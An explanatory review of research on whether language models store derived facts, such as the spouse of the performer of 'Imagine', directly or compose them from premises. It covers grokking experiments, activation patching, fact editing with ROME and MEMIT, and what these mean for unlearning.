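# Derived facts stored separately from their premises in language models

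## What it means for a derived fact to be stored separately

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. After enough training, it completes many factual sentences correctly. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in anything like a table of records. Some of the facts it can produce follow from others, and such derived facts can be stored in more than one way. For example, a spreadsheet can calculate a person's age from their date of birth, so that correcting the date also corrects the age. If someone instead types the age into its own column, it stays wrong after the date is corrected.

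Which of these a language model resembles matters for correcting or removing a fact in it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if a model recalls complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the base facts will never be enough, because the change cannot spread to the complex facts.

### One example and its terms

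The performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, and John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Together, these facts give the answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", which neither gives alone. The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models process such questions.

An *atomic fact* is a single fact that can be written as subject, relation and object, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) or (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). A *derived fact* follows from one or more other facts, called its *premises*. A *composed fact* is a derived fact whose derivation chains two or more atomic facts end to end. The two facts above give the composed fact that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono. "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a *two-hop question*, in which the first hop goes from the song to Lennon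 and the second from Lennon to Ono. Lennon, whom the question describes but doesn't name, is the *bridge entity*, the object of the first fact and the subject of the second.

A relation can be written as a function from subject to object. If $e_1$ is the song, $e_2$ is Lennon and $e_3$ is Ono, the premises are $r_1(e_1) = e_2$ and $r_2(e_2) = e_3$, and the composed fact is $r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3$. A function has exactly one value, but a subject can have several objects for the same relation (Lennon had an earlier wife, Cynthia Powell), so Yang and colleagues use either the only object or the best-known one.

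The logical relation between a premise and a derived fact doesn't determine what a model's weights contain. A model could have learned the composed fact first, from a magazine profile of Ono, and never have been trained on a sentence that directly states who performed the song.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the same song to contrast two ways a model may answer. In *chain of thought*, the model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, in this case that the performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono. Alternatively, the model may have to reply "Yoko Ono" immediately. If it does so by combining the two stored facts internally, without writing the intermediate step, it performs *latent composition*. Once the model has written "John Lennon", it reads the name as input, and the second hop becomes a plain question about a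 named person. An immediate answer is produced without this help, and its origin is in doubt.

### Composition, direct storage, or both

Suppose a model is asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and immediately answers "Yoko Ono". It may have composed the answer when asked, with an early part of the computation turning "the performer of Imagine" into some representation of Lennon and a later part retrieving his spouse. Or its weights may link the question to the answer without an intermediate step that represents Lennon, which is called *direct storage*. Biran and colleagues describe this possibility as a model treating the two-hop query as a single relation, something like "performer's spouse", with the song as its subject.

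A model could both memorize a derived fact and be able to derive it from its premises. Training does not obviously push it toward using only one route, since the loss (the number that training drives down) measures only how well the model predicts the text. As Balesni and colleagues note, the loss does not depend on whether the model reaches an answer by memorization or by two-hop reasoning. Yang and colleagues think it unlikely that a single procedure governs a large model's predictions. They expect a mixture of pathways, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to multi-hop reasoning. Researchers who study small models call the two routes the memorizing circuit and the generalizing circuit.

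A derived fact is stored separately from its premises, in the sense that matters for editing and deletion, if someone can change a premise without changing the derived answer. "Stored separately" thus describes dependence more than location, and the two facts could be in the same layer of the network and still be separate.

That suggests a test by intervention. An experimenter could edit the first premise so that the performer of "Imagine" becomes Elvis Presley, delete that premise, or delete only the conclusion. For the edit, we assume that the model can already name Priscilla Presley as Elvis's spouse. If the intervention works perfectly and changes nothing else, the immediate answer to the two-hop question should be as follows.

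| How the model reaches the answer | First premise edited to Elvis Presley | First premise deleted | Only the conclusion deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition at question time | Priscilla Presley | No answer, or a guess | Yoko Ono, recomposed from the premises |
| Direct storage | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono | No answer, or a guess |
| Both routes | Either name, depending on which route is stronger | Yoko Ono, from direct storage | Yoko Ono, by composition |

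Testing whether a model stores a derived fact directly, composes it from its premises, or can do both requires two deletions, each on a fresh copy of the model. If the model still answers correctly after the premise is deleted, it stores the conclusion directly, but it may also be able to compose it. If it still answers correctly after the conclusion is deleted, it can compose the answer, but it may also have stored the conclusion directly before the deletion.

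The composition cell in the last column is slightly odd because there is no separate conclusion to delete. Stopping the model from saying "Yoko Ono" here means damaging a premise, damaging the combining step, or training in a new response that masks the composed one. Under direct storage, a model that has lost the conclusion can still recover it by chain of thought, since both premises are intact.

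### Premises with more than one copy

The table assumes that each premise is stored once in the weights, which is doubtful. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, one of the best-known methods for editing a single fact. The paper lists as a limitation that the associations ROME edits run in one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" count as two entries, and changing both takes two edits. By the same logic, "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and "John Lennon performed Imagine" may need separate edits. Balesni and colleagues also allow that a model might store some facts redundantly.

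A model may hold more than one copy of a premise, which makes every prediction about premises less decisive. Suppose a model has no direct storage and composes every time, but holds two copies of the first premise. An editor changes one copy, checks that the model now names Elvis Presley as the performer, and asks the two-hop question. If the model uses the other copy to answer, it still says Yoko Ono, as direct storage would predict. Deletion has the same problem. If an old answer survives a changed premise, that is evidence that something else in the weights supports it, but this may be a second copy of the premise.

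### Why a correct answer proves little

Before any intervention, all three possibilities predict the same reply, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one holds, or even whether the model used both premises. A *shortcut* is any route to a correct two-hop answer that bypasses at least one premise, such as direct storage or a lucky guess based on frequency.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes two shortcuts, using a prompt that asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model should first identify the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in a lot of text, so a model may have linked them regardless of what the question asks about her, which is a subject-object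 shortcut. It may also use a relation-object shortcut, completing "the country of" with "United States" because that country so often follows those words, whoever the subject is. The "Imagine" example is especially prone to the subject-object shortcut, since any long article about the song is likely to mention Ono.

One defence is to remove part of the question and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Biran and colleagues prompt the model with "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and discard the example if either prompt yields Yoko Ono. This catches a model that answers from a fragment, but not one whose weights link the complete question directly to the answer, because that model needs all the words and still never retrieves Lennon as an intermediate step. Yang and Kassner's group also filter by the likely source of the link, keeping only questions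 whose subject and answer never appear in the same document in a large collection of training text. Most commercial models' training data are secret, so for those models the collection can only approximate the real data.

A wrong answer is hardly more informative, because the model may lack one of the premises, or it may have both and fail to combine them. Careful tests therefore also include a single-hop question for each premise.

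### Looking inside, and intervening

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector that a stack of layers then updates one after another. The vector of a token after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. For token $i$ and layer $l$,

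$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the attention part and $m$ the MLP part. The model reads its prediction off the last token's hidden state at the top of the stack.

Information moves only upward through the layers, which limits latent composition. As Balesni and colleagues explain, the model must look up the performer in an earlier layer than the one that supplies the spouse. If the first fact is stored in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, the model retrieves Lennon too late to look up his spouse. Writing his name down solves this, because the name then re-enters at the first layer. So a model can hold both premises and fail to combine them. Similarly, an edit to a premise can fail to change its consequences because the premise is stored at the wrong depth, even in a model that stores no conclusions directly.

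The *logit lens* is a way of reading a hidden state as a word. A transformer's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that same step to a hidden state $x^l$ from the middle of the stack:

$$\text{softmax}(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U).$$

The logit lens gives a probability for Lennon's name at each layer when applied to the final token of "the performer of Imagine". Yang and colleagues measure "entity recall" this way, using only the first token of the name. For Lennon this would presumably be "John", which is also the first name of many other people. A high probability also doesn't show that the answer depends on Lennon. The model could represent him but produce "Ono" by a direct route that doesn't use that representation.

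*Activation patching* tests whether a model's output depends on a particular hidden state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on one prompt and saving its hidden states, then running it on a similar prompt while overwriting a chosen hidden state with the saved one, and seeing how the output changes. The first prompt might ask for the spouse of the performer of "Heartbreak Hotel", an Elvis Presley song, and the second might ask the same about "Imagine". If replacing one hidden state changes the answer from "Yoko Ono" to "Priscilla Presley", that state carries something the answer depends on. That could be the performer's identity, but it could also be the song's title, which a direct route from song to spouse would use too. A patch only traces what differs between the two prompts, so what the test can show depends heavily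 on the choice of prompts.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a state from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the spoiled run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to produce the output. Spoiling one component has no effect because the other still works, but if both are spoiled, restoring either one brings the answer back. A model with both composition and direct storage would behave much like this, so an experimenter who spoils only one route at a time could conclude that neither matters.

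*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on a small, chosen set of texts. Researchers use it to teach models invented facts that no earlier training text can have contained, for instance that a fictional Russ has a spouse called Hay. It is also a crude way to edit a model's facts, for instance by training it on "the performer of Imagine is Elvis Presley" until it produces that statement. The training specifies what the model should output, but not how its weights produce it.

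*Locate-then-edit* methods try to be more precise. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, starts with a tracing step that is itself a kind of patching. Meng and colleagues run the model on a factual prompt, run it again with noise added to the subject's tokens so that the prediction suffers, and then repeat the noisy run while restoring one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. This guides the choice of an MLP layer to edit. They treat one weight matrix $W$ in that layer as a memory that returns a value vector for a key vector. The key $k_*$ stands for the subject, here "Imagine", and comes from averaging the layer's internal activity at the subject's last token over texts with different openings. The value $v_*$ comes from an optimization: it is a vector that makes the model predict the new object when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing what the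 model predicts after "Imagine is a". The edit then solves

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values. In words, the new matrix $\hat{W}$ must return the new value for the edited subject and should disturb everything else as little as possible.

MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) spread each change over a range of MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). They also drop the strict condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ and instead minimize the squared error on old and new facts together, which allows a single formula for a whole batch. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this relaxation as the major difference between the two methods.

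Neither calculation contains a term for Ono or Priscilla Presley. The two-hop question mentions "Imagine", so the edited layer should receive roughly the same key and return the altered value. Whether later layers then retrieve Presley's spouse depends on the rest of the network, which the edit did not change.

*Unlearning* tries to make a trained model stop holding or revealing chosen information, usually through fine-tuning. The simplest method adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, normally while training it on other text to protect its remaining abilities. Another method trains the model to reply that it does not know. Both methods target a chosen list of sentences. If the list contains only the composed fact about Ono, the two premises that imply it remain in the model. *Deep unlearning* is the stricter goal of removing a fact so that nobody can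 deduce it from what the model retains.

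## How small models move from memorized answers to composition

Commercial training data is secret, but researchers can invent a set of facts and train a small model on them from scratch, so that they know exactly which composed facts the model has seen. In the founding experiment of this kind, reported in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), the model first memorized composed answers and only much later, with continued training on the same data, learned to compose the underlying facts.

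### The experiment

The invented facts form a random knowledge graph, a set of entities connected by relations. The main version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each leading to another entity picked at random, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Each entity has 20 possible first hops, and each of those has 20 possible second hops, so the atomic facts imply 800,000 composed facts. Because the connections are random, the model can't guess answers from general patterns, the way it might guess that a French singer has a French spouse.

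Wang and colleagues split the atomic facts 95:5. We call the 38,000 facts in the larger set *practised* (their term is "in-distribution") and the 2,000 in the smaller set *isolated* ("out-of-distribution"). The training data contain every atomic fact from both sets, plus a random sample of the composed facts whose premises are both practised, so no composed fact in training has an isolated premise. In the main run, this sample contains 273,600 of the roughly 722,000 composed facts that the practised facts imply, or 7.2 for each practised fact.

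After training, the model is tested on two-hop questions that the training sample left out. Questions about practised facts test whether it has learned to compose. Questions that chain two isolated facts test whether it can compose any facts it has learned or only those it has practised composing.

The model is an eight-layer transformer of the same type as GPT-2. Each entity and each relation is one token, so the "Imagine" question would have three tokens: "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse". The model reads these and is trained only to predict the final entity. Zhang and Chen (2026) caution in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that findings from answer-only training may not hold for ordinary language models, which learn to predict every token.

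After about 14,000 training steps of 512 examples each, or about 23 passes through the data, the model was over 99% accurate on both the atomic and the composed facts in its training data. Its accuracy on the left-out questions about practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%, although by then it could correctly produce both premises for nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on these questions rose to almost 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

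Accuracy on questions that chain two isolated facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million training steps. Larger models needed fewer steps to learn composition, and two-token entity names slowed learning, but neither changed the overall pattern.

### What changed inside the model

To see how the model reached its answers, Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They applied both to 300 composed facts from the training data of a run with a ratio of 9.0. The model answers these correctly throughout grokking, so any change they found had to be in how it got there. With "Imagine" as the example, the tracing goes like this:

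1. Run the model on "Imagine", "performer", "spouse" and record its hidden states. It answers "Yoko Ono".
2. Replace one token with a random alternative of the same type that leads to a different answer, for instance another relation in place of "performer". Run the model again and record the hidden states.
3. Repeat the original run, but overwrite one hidden state at the position of the replaced token with the state from the altered run. Let the later layers finish their work and see whether the answer changes.

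The *causal strength* of that hidden state is the share of examples in which the answer changes. It ranges from 0, where the answer never depends on the state, to 1, where it always does.

After grokking, the model looks up the first fact by layer 5. At that layer, its hidden state at "performer" represents John Lennon, and its hidden state at "spouse" represents only the relation. The layers above apply the relation to Lennon and produce Yoko Ono.

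Before grokking, the logit lens already showed Lennon at "performer" in layer 5, but overwriting that state had very little effect on the answer. The model reads "performer" before "spouse", so its hidden states at "performer" are the same whether or not "spouse" follows. Training on the atomic fact teaches the model to answer "John Lennon" from that position, so he should appear there even if the model doesn't use him to reach the two-hop answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that before grokking the model was very likely mostly memorizing, linking the three input tokens directly to the answer.

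The weak causal effect and the low accuracy on left-out questions together make a good case for direct storage. The weak effect alone wouldn't be enough, because in a model with both routes, a strong stored answer could hide a working composition route, as in the OR gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. But a working composition route would also have let the model answer the left-out questions, and the model got at most 9.2% of those right.

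During grokking, the causal strength of the Lennon state grows considerably, even for composed facts that the model had memorized. The model therefore comes to rely more on composition than on whatever remains of the stored answers. Those answers may still be present and might resurface if someone damaged the composition route, but the experiment did not test this.

The tracing also doesn't show whether the hidden state matters because it represents Lennon or because it carries the wording of the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment at the ratio of 7.2 with a patch that distinguishes these explanations. They took the bridge entity's hidden state from a different atomic fact with the same object, such as one about another song Lennon performed, and copied it into the two-hop question. A model that relies on Lennon's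 identity should still answer correctly. Early in training the patched model mostly answered incorrectly, but it began to answer correctly as accuracy on left-out questions about practised facts rose.

### How much each route has to store

By 14,000 steps, the model's performance on its training data can barely improve, so something else must drive later changes. Wang and colleagues attribute them to competition between the memorizing and generalizing circuits, both of which can fit the data. The memorizing circuit stores each atomic fact and each trained composed fact separately. The generalizing circuit stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those used as second hops.

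In the main run, a model that memorizes the answers must store 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 composed facts, or 313,600 items. A model that composes them must store the 40,000 atomic facts and up to 40,000 copies, or at most 80,000 items. (The true limit is slightly lower, because only the 38,000 practised facts serve as second hops in training.) Memorizing therefore requires storing almost four times as many items.

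Weight decay, a standard part of training that continually shrinks the weights, favours solutions that fit the data while storing less in the weights. Wang and colleagues also point to a bias in the training process towards simpler solutions. The memorizing circuit forms first, but with enough training these pressures move the model towards the generalizing circuit. If this explanation is right, stronger weight decay should make grokking happen sooner and weaker weight decay should delay it. Wang and colleagues varied the weight decay and found both effects.

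The count also shows why the ratio of composed to atomic facts sets the speed of the change. If there are $N$ atomic facts and $\phi$ trained composed facts for each practised fact, then

$$\frac{\text{items for memorizing}}{\text{items for composing}} \geq \frac{N(1 + 0.95\phi)}{2N} = \frac{1 + 0.95\phi}{2}.$$

$N$ cancels out. Doubling the number of entities doubles the storage that each circuit needs and leaves their relative cost as it was. Raising $\phi$ adds to the cost of memorizing, while composing still takes no more than 80,000 items in a world of 2,000 entities:

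| Composed facts per practised fact ($\phi$) | Composed facts in training | Items for memorizing | Multiple of the 80,000 for composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 245,200 | 3.1 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 3.9 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 4.8 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 518,800 | 6.5 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 9.1 |

The experiments support this. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities but kept the ratio at 9.0, the gap between fitting the training data and answering left-out questions stayed about the same, measured in passes through the data. When they raised the ratio, the gap shrank. At 18.0, the model answered 96.7% of the left-out questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay. Earlier work had tied grokking to a critical amount of data, but these results suggest that the makeup of the data matters instead.

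But counting facts is only a rough measure of how complicated a circuit is. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested the two-copy idea a different way, by measuring how much information small models can hold. Earlier research had estimated that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. Johnston and colleagues trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on two-hop questions about fictional people. They then calculated how much information each model must contain if it stores one copy of each fact, two copies, or every two-hop answer separately.

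The results fitted the limit of 2 bits per parameter far better under the assumption of two copies than under the others. Johnston and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive, and their models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-hop questions, so the limit itself is a bit uncertain. With chain of thought, which brings the bridge entity back in at the first layer, the results were consistent with a single copy.

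Johnston and colleagues also trained models on data with 4 relations per person instead of 17, and ten two-hop questions for every single-hop question. Some very small models memorized the two-hop answers one by one and never learned to compose, even though composition takes less storage and would have given them better results. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these models fill their limited capacity with two-hop answers early on, which leaves no room for the atomic facts that composition requires.

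### The second copy and what it implies for editing

To compose two facts, the model needs two copies of the second fact. It stores the name of Lennon's spouse in its lower layers for direct questions, but when it must first work out that the question is about Lennon, the computation has already passed those layers by the time it finds him. Training creates the copy in the upper layers only for facts that serve as the second hop of some trained composition, because nothing else requires one.

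When the model tried to chain two isolated facts, Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 still represented the right bridge entity and the right second relation, but the upper layers lacked the fact connecting them, so the model failed completely. They got a model to compose isolated facts by making its upper and lower layers share weights. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, did so in a standard transformer by also training it on every atomic fact in the position of a second hop.

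Each atomic fact used in the training compositions is a premise of about 14 trained composed facts on average (273,600 composed facts with two premises each, spread over 38,000 atomic facts). The circuits suggest that changing an atomic fact while the model is still memorizing would leave those composed answers unchanged, though Wang and colleagues did not edit their models to test this.

After grokking, the effect of an edit should depend on which hop the edited fact supplies. If an editor changes the performer of "Imagine" in the lower layers, the answers to both the direct question and the two-hop question should change, because the model uses the same lower copy for the direct question and the first hop. If the editor instead changes Lennon's spouse in the lower layers, the direct question "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" would get the new answer, but the question about the spouse of the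 performer of "Imagine" would still get "Yoko Ono" from the upper layers. As with any duplicated premise, the surviving answer would make it look as if the model stored the derived fact directly. Deleting only the lower copy would have the same effect. Some editing methods therefore try to change the upper copy too.

### Comparisons need only one copy

Some derived facts don't have this problem. For example, a model can work out that John Lennon is younger than Yoko Ono by looking up both ages at once, because neither lookup depends on the other. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, giving each entity one of 20 ordered values for each attribute. They split these atomic facts 90:10 and again drew the training comparisons only from the larger set. The model had to say whether one entity's value was lower than, equal to or higher than another's.

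The model again learned to compare values through grokking, but this time it also succeeded with isolated facts. Causal tracing showed that the lower layers retrieved both values in parallel and the upper layers only compared them, so one copy of each value seems to be enough. This again suggests that changing a person's age in the lower layers would update every comparison involving that person.

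In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues removed the isolated facts from the training data. The model could learn about the entities in those facts only from 108,000 comparisons with other entities, whose values the training data did state. It could then compare the entities with missing values to each other with 99.3% accuracy. When asked directly for the missing values, it gave most of them correctly. In this case, the model learned premises missing from its training data by working them out from their consequences.

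### Whether grokking creates the composing path

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, argue that grokking does not give a model a new way of reasoning. They report that models follow identical paths when composing practised facts, whether or not they have grokked. On their account, the path forms early in training, and grokking slowly connects more of the memorized facts to it.

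They used a graph of the same size with the same 95:5 split. Their model shares weights between layers, so it can eventually compose isolated facts too. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to represent the right bridge entity in questions about isolated facts, but its answers to them became reliably correct only after a million steps. He and colleagues then trained a model on extra compositions that paired isolated facts with practised ones, with the isolated fact first in some and second in others. Within 300,000 steps, the logit lens showed the right bridge entity in the middle layers for every question about two isolated facts that this model answered correctly. They conclude that with enough compositions in its training data, a model can reach an equivalent solution without the long delay.

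Much of the disagreement comes from the settings. He and colleagues use "grokking" for late success on isolated facts, which Wang and colleagues' standard model never achieved. He and colleagues also trained at a ratio of 18.0, where Wang and colleagues' model composed practised facts almost from the start. Based on the storage count, we would expect an early path for practised facts at that ratio. Its presence there doesn't show that one exists at 7.2, where the standard model got at most 9.2% of left-out questions right before grokking and Zhang and colleagues' early patches mostly failed.

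The logit lens can't settle this question, because Wang et al. found a readable bridge entity at a stage when the answer barely depended on it. He et al. limit their findings to models with shared weights. For a standard transformer at a moderate ratio, the evidence still favours a real change from memorized answers to composition. He et al. are right that this change doesn't require long training, but that fits the earlier finding that a high enough ratio removes the delay.

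In one run, the only extra compositions He and colleagues added had isolated facts as second hops. Accuracy on questions about isolated facts rose late, just as in grokking, but the model reached the right answers without a readable bridge entity. They call this "fake grokking". A missing bridge entity is weak evidence by itself that a model isn't composing, because Johnston and colleagues found that probes (simple classifiers trained to read an entity from hidden states) could not clearly separate composing models from memorizing ones. But the fake-grokked models also behaved differently when He and colleagues later fine-tuned them on 2,000 new atomic facts. They memorized the facts and did not learn to combine them with old ones.

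Models that represented the bridge entity could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the right bridge entity but failed to produce the answer, despite the shared weights. Editing a fact by fine-tuning could therefore change the answers to questions that use it as the first hop but not to those that use it as the second.

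## Which facts small models can compose

A standard small transformer can learn to compose practised facts, but Wang and colleagues never got one to chain two isolated facts. Their result doesn't show which of the two facts caused the failure. The training data might contain composed questions that use the performer of "Imagine" but none that use Lennon's spouse, or the reverse. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested both mixed cases with the same graph size, eight-layer design and ratio of 7.2 composed facts per practised fact.

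### The second hop has to be practised

Like Wang and colleagues' model, their model first memorized its training data and then learned to compose practised facts. Much later, in a third stage, it learned to answer questions with an isolated first hop and a practised second hop, but it never learned to answer questions with an isolated second hop. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3.5 million training steps, accuracy was 100% with two practised facts, over 80% with only the first hop isolated, and almost zero whenever the second hop was isolated.

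A practised fact can fail as a second hop too. Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain practised facts as second hops, but kept questions that used them as first hops. The model then failed on held-out questions that needed those facts as second hops, while its other answers didn't suffer. Stating the facts directly in the training data didn't help. So a model can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" only if another composed question in its training data goes through Lennon to his spouse, such as one about "Jealous Guy", another Lennon song. Facts that served as second hops more often became usable sooner.

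An isolated first hop can work because the direct question and the two-hop question share the same hidden state at "performer". But that state must also resemble the ones from which the upper layers learned to find Lennon's spouse. Ye and colleagues measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. During memorization, states for the same bridge entity pointed in scattered directions. The states from practised facts then came to point in similar directions, and those from isolated facts aligned with them later, as accuracy on isolated first hops rose. This happened when practised facts made up 80% of the atomic facts, but not at 50% or 30%.

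Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it relies on an overlap between two kinds of input rather than a general ability to use any fact as a first hop. This limitation matters little for editing, because the model must be using the isolated fact. No training question contained these composed answers, and the model couldn't guess them because the graph is random.

### Conclusions whose premises nobody taught

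Ye and colleagues also trained a model only on composed questions, so no training text stated an atomic fact such as who performed "Imagine". The model still learned to answer composed questions left out of training, although it took much longer than a model that also saw the practised atomic facts.

A model can therefore hold conclusions without having been taught their premises separately. Suppose it learns that the performers of "Imagine" and "Jealous Guy" have the same spouse and the same birthplace, and it also learns who the father of the performer of "Jealous Guy" is. If it can then name the father of the performer of "Imagine", its weights must represent the two performers as the same person. This representation serves as a premise even if the model has no name for him.

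Whether the model can also state the premise depends on the rest of the training data. In one run, Ye and colleagues removed some of the practised atomic facts and kept the composed questions that used them. The model could supply the missing facts when asked directly, and it learned to do so at about the time it learned to compose. It had learned to turn that kind of hidden state into a name from other atomic facts with the same objects. In another run, they removed all the practised atomic facts and kept only the isolated ones. The model named some of the missing objects correctly at first, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on composed questions kept rising.

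This means that asking for a fact directly is not enough to check that it has been deleted. A model like the one in the second run could fail to answer "Who performed 'Imagine'?" and still answer questions about the performer's spouse, birthplace and father.

### What the upper layers learn from an atomic fact

Zhang and colleagues also ran their patching test, which swaps one hidden state for Lennon with another, at layer 5 using states from isolated facts. These patches began to work later than those from practised facts, at the same time as isolated first hops did. As a control, they replaced the state with random noise, and accuracy dropped, so the model uses that state. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, in case the original answer was already present there.

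Ye and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test. In effect, they copied the state for the performer of "Imagine" into a question about the birthplace of the performer of "Heartbreak Hotel", and counted a success only if the model gave Lennon's birthplace. This almost never worked during memorization but did later, mainly for states from the middle layers.

Wang and colleagues found that the upper layers lack the fact needed for an isolated second hop. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between what the upper layers must do for one-hop and two-hop questions. When the input is "John Lennon" and "spouse", the lower layers look up the answer, and the state at "spouse" represents Ono by layer 5. The upper layers only have to pass that representation to the output. When the input is "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse", the upper layers must retrieve Lennon from the "performer"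 position and then find his spouse.

If the upper layers merely pass an answer on, a single matrix should be able to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues collected hidden states at the last relation token, both after an intermediate layer $\ell$ and after the final layer $L$. They then fitted a matrix $W$ such that

$$h^{(L)} \approx W h^{(\ell)}$$

and tested it on examples they had not used for the fit. For atomic facts, the fit from layer 5 was nearly perfect. For two-hop questions it was much worse.

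A poor fit only shows that the upper layers do something more complicated for two-hop questions. In a second, more specific test, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between two positions in layers 6 to 8. Stopping "spouse" from attending to "John Lennon" in the direct question had only a minor effect, but stopping "spouse" from attending to "performer" in the two-hop question cut accuracy to nearly zero. In the lower layers, the pattern was reversed. Training on an atomic fact therefore does not push the upper layers to store it, which is why the model also needs training on questions that use the fact as the second hop.

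### Longer chains need more questions and more layers

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the problem to three and four hops. They trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on questions in simple English, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, and the training data always include all the atomic facts. They counted a chain length as learned if the model correctly answered more than 80% of the questions held out of training.

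| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions when the model succeeded | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. The exact rate is uncertain because they tested only three chain lengths and a few training-set sizes, and two-hop questions might need fewer than 20,000 examples. But the increase is clear, since accuracy was only 6.3% with a million four-hop questions. The cause seems to be the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough.

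Teaching shorter chains first reduced the number of questions needed to 40,000 for three hops and 100,000 for four. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

Patching showed that the model looks up one bridge entity after another in successive layers. The first had most of its effect on the answer in layer 1 and the second in layers 2 and 3, with later ones higher up. Longer chains should therefore need deeper models, and tests on a smaller dataset bear this out:

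| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Yao and colleagues also argue theoretically that a transformer's depth must grow with the number of hops $k$. They imagine that Alice, who knows the relations in the question, and Bob, who knows the starting entity, run the transformer together.

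1. The question names the relations before the entity. Alice can therefore compute the hidden states for her part without any information from Bob.
2. Bob computes the states for the last four tokens, beginning with the entity. For each of these tokens, each attention head in each layer brings him one vector from Alice's part. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, and vectors of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, Alice sends at most $4LHdp$ bits.
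3. These bits must tell Bob which answer belongs to every possible starting entity. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose chains of length $k$ produce at least $(3/2)^k$ different mappings from entities to answers. To distinguish them, Alice needs more than $k/2$ bits.

Putting the two amounts together gives

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

The second step assumes that where each head attends doesn't depend on the starting entity. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable but leave open whether the result holds without it. The bound also applies to the worst choice of relations, and its constant is tiny. For their 12-layer model, with $d = 768$, $H = 12$ and 16-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. So the theorem supports linear growth in principle, but it can't explain why three-hop questions needed about four layers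 in the experiments.

### Putting the second fact where the model needs it

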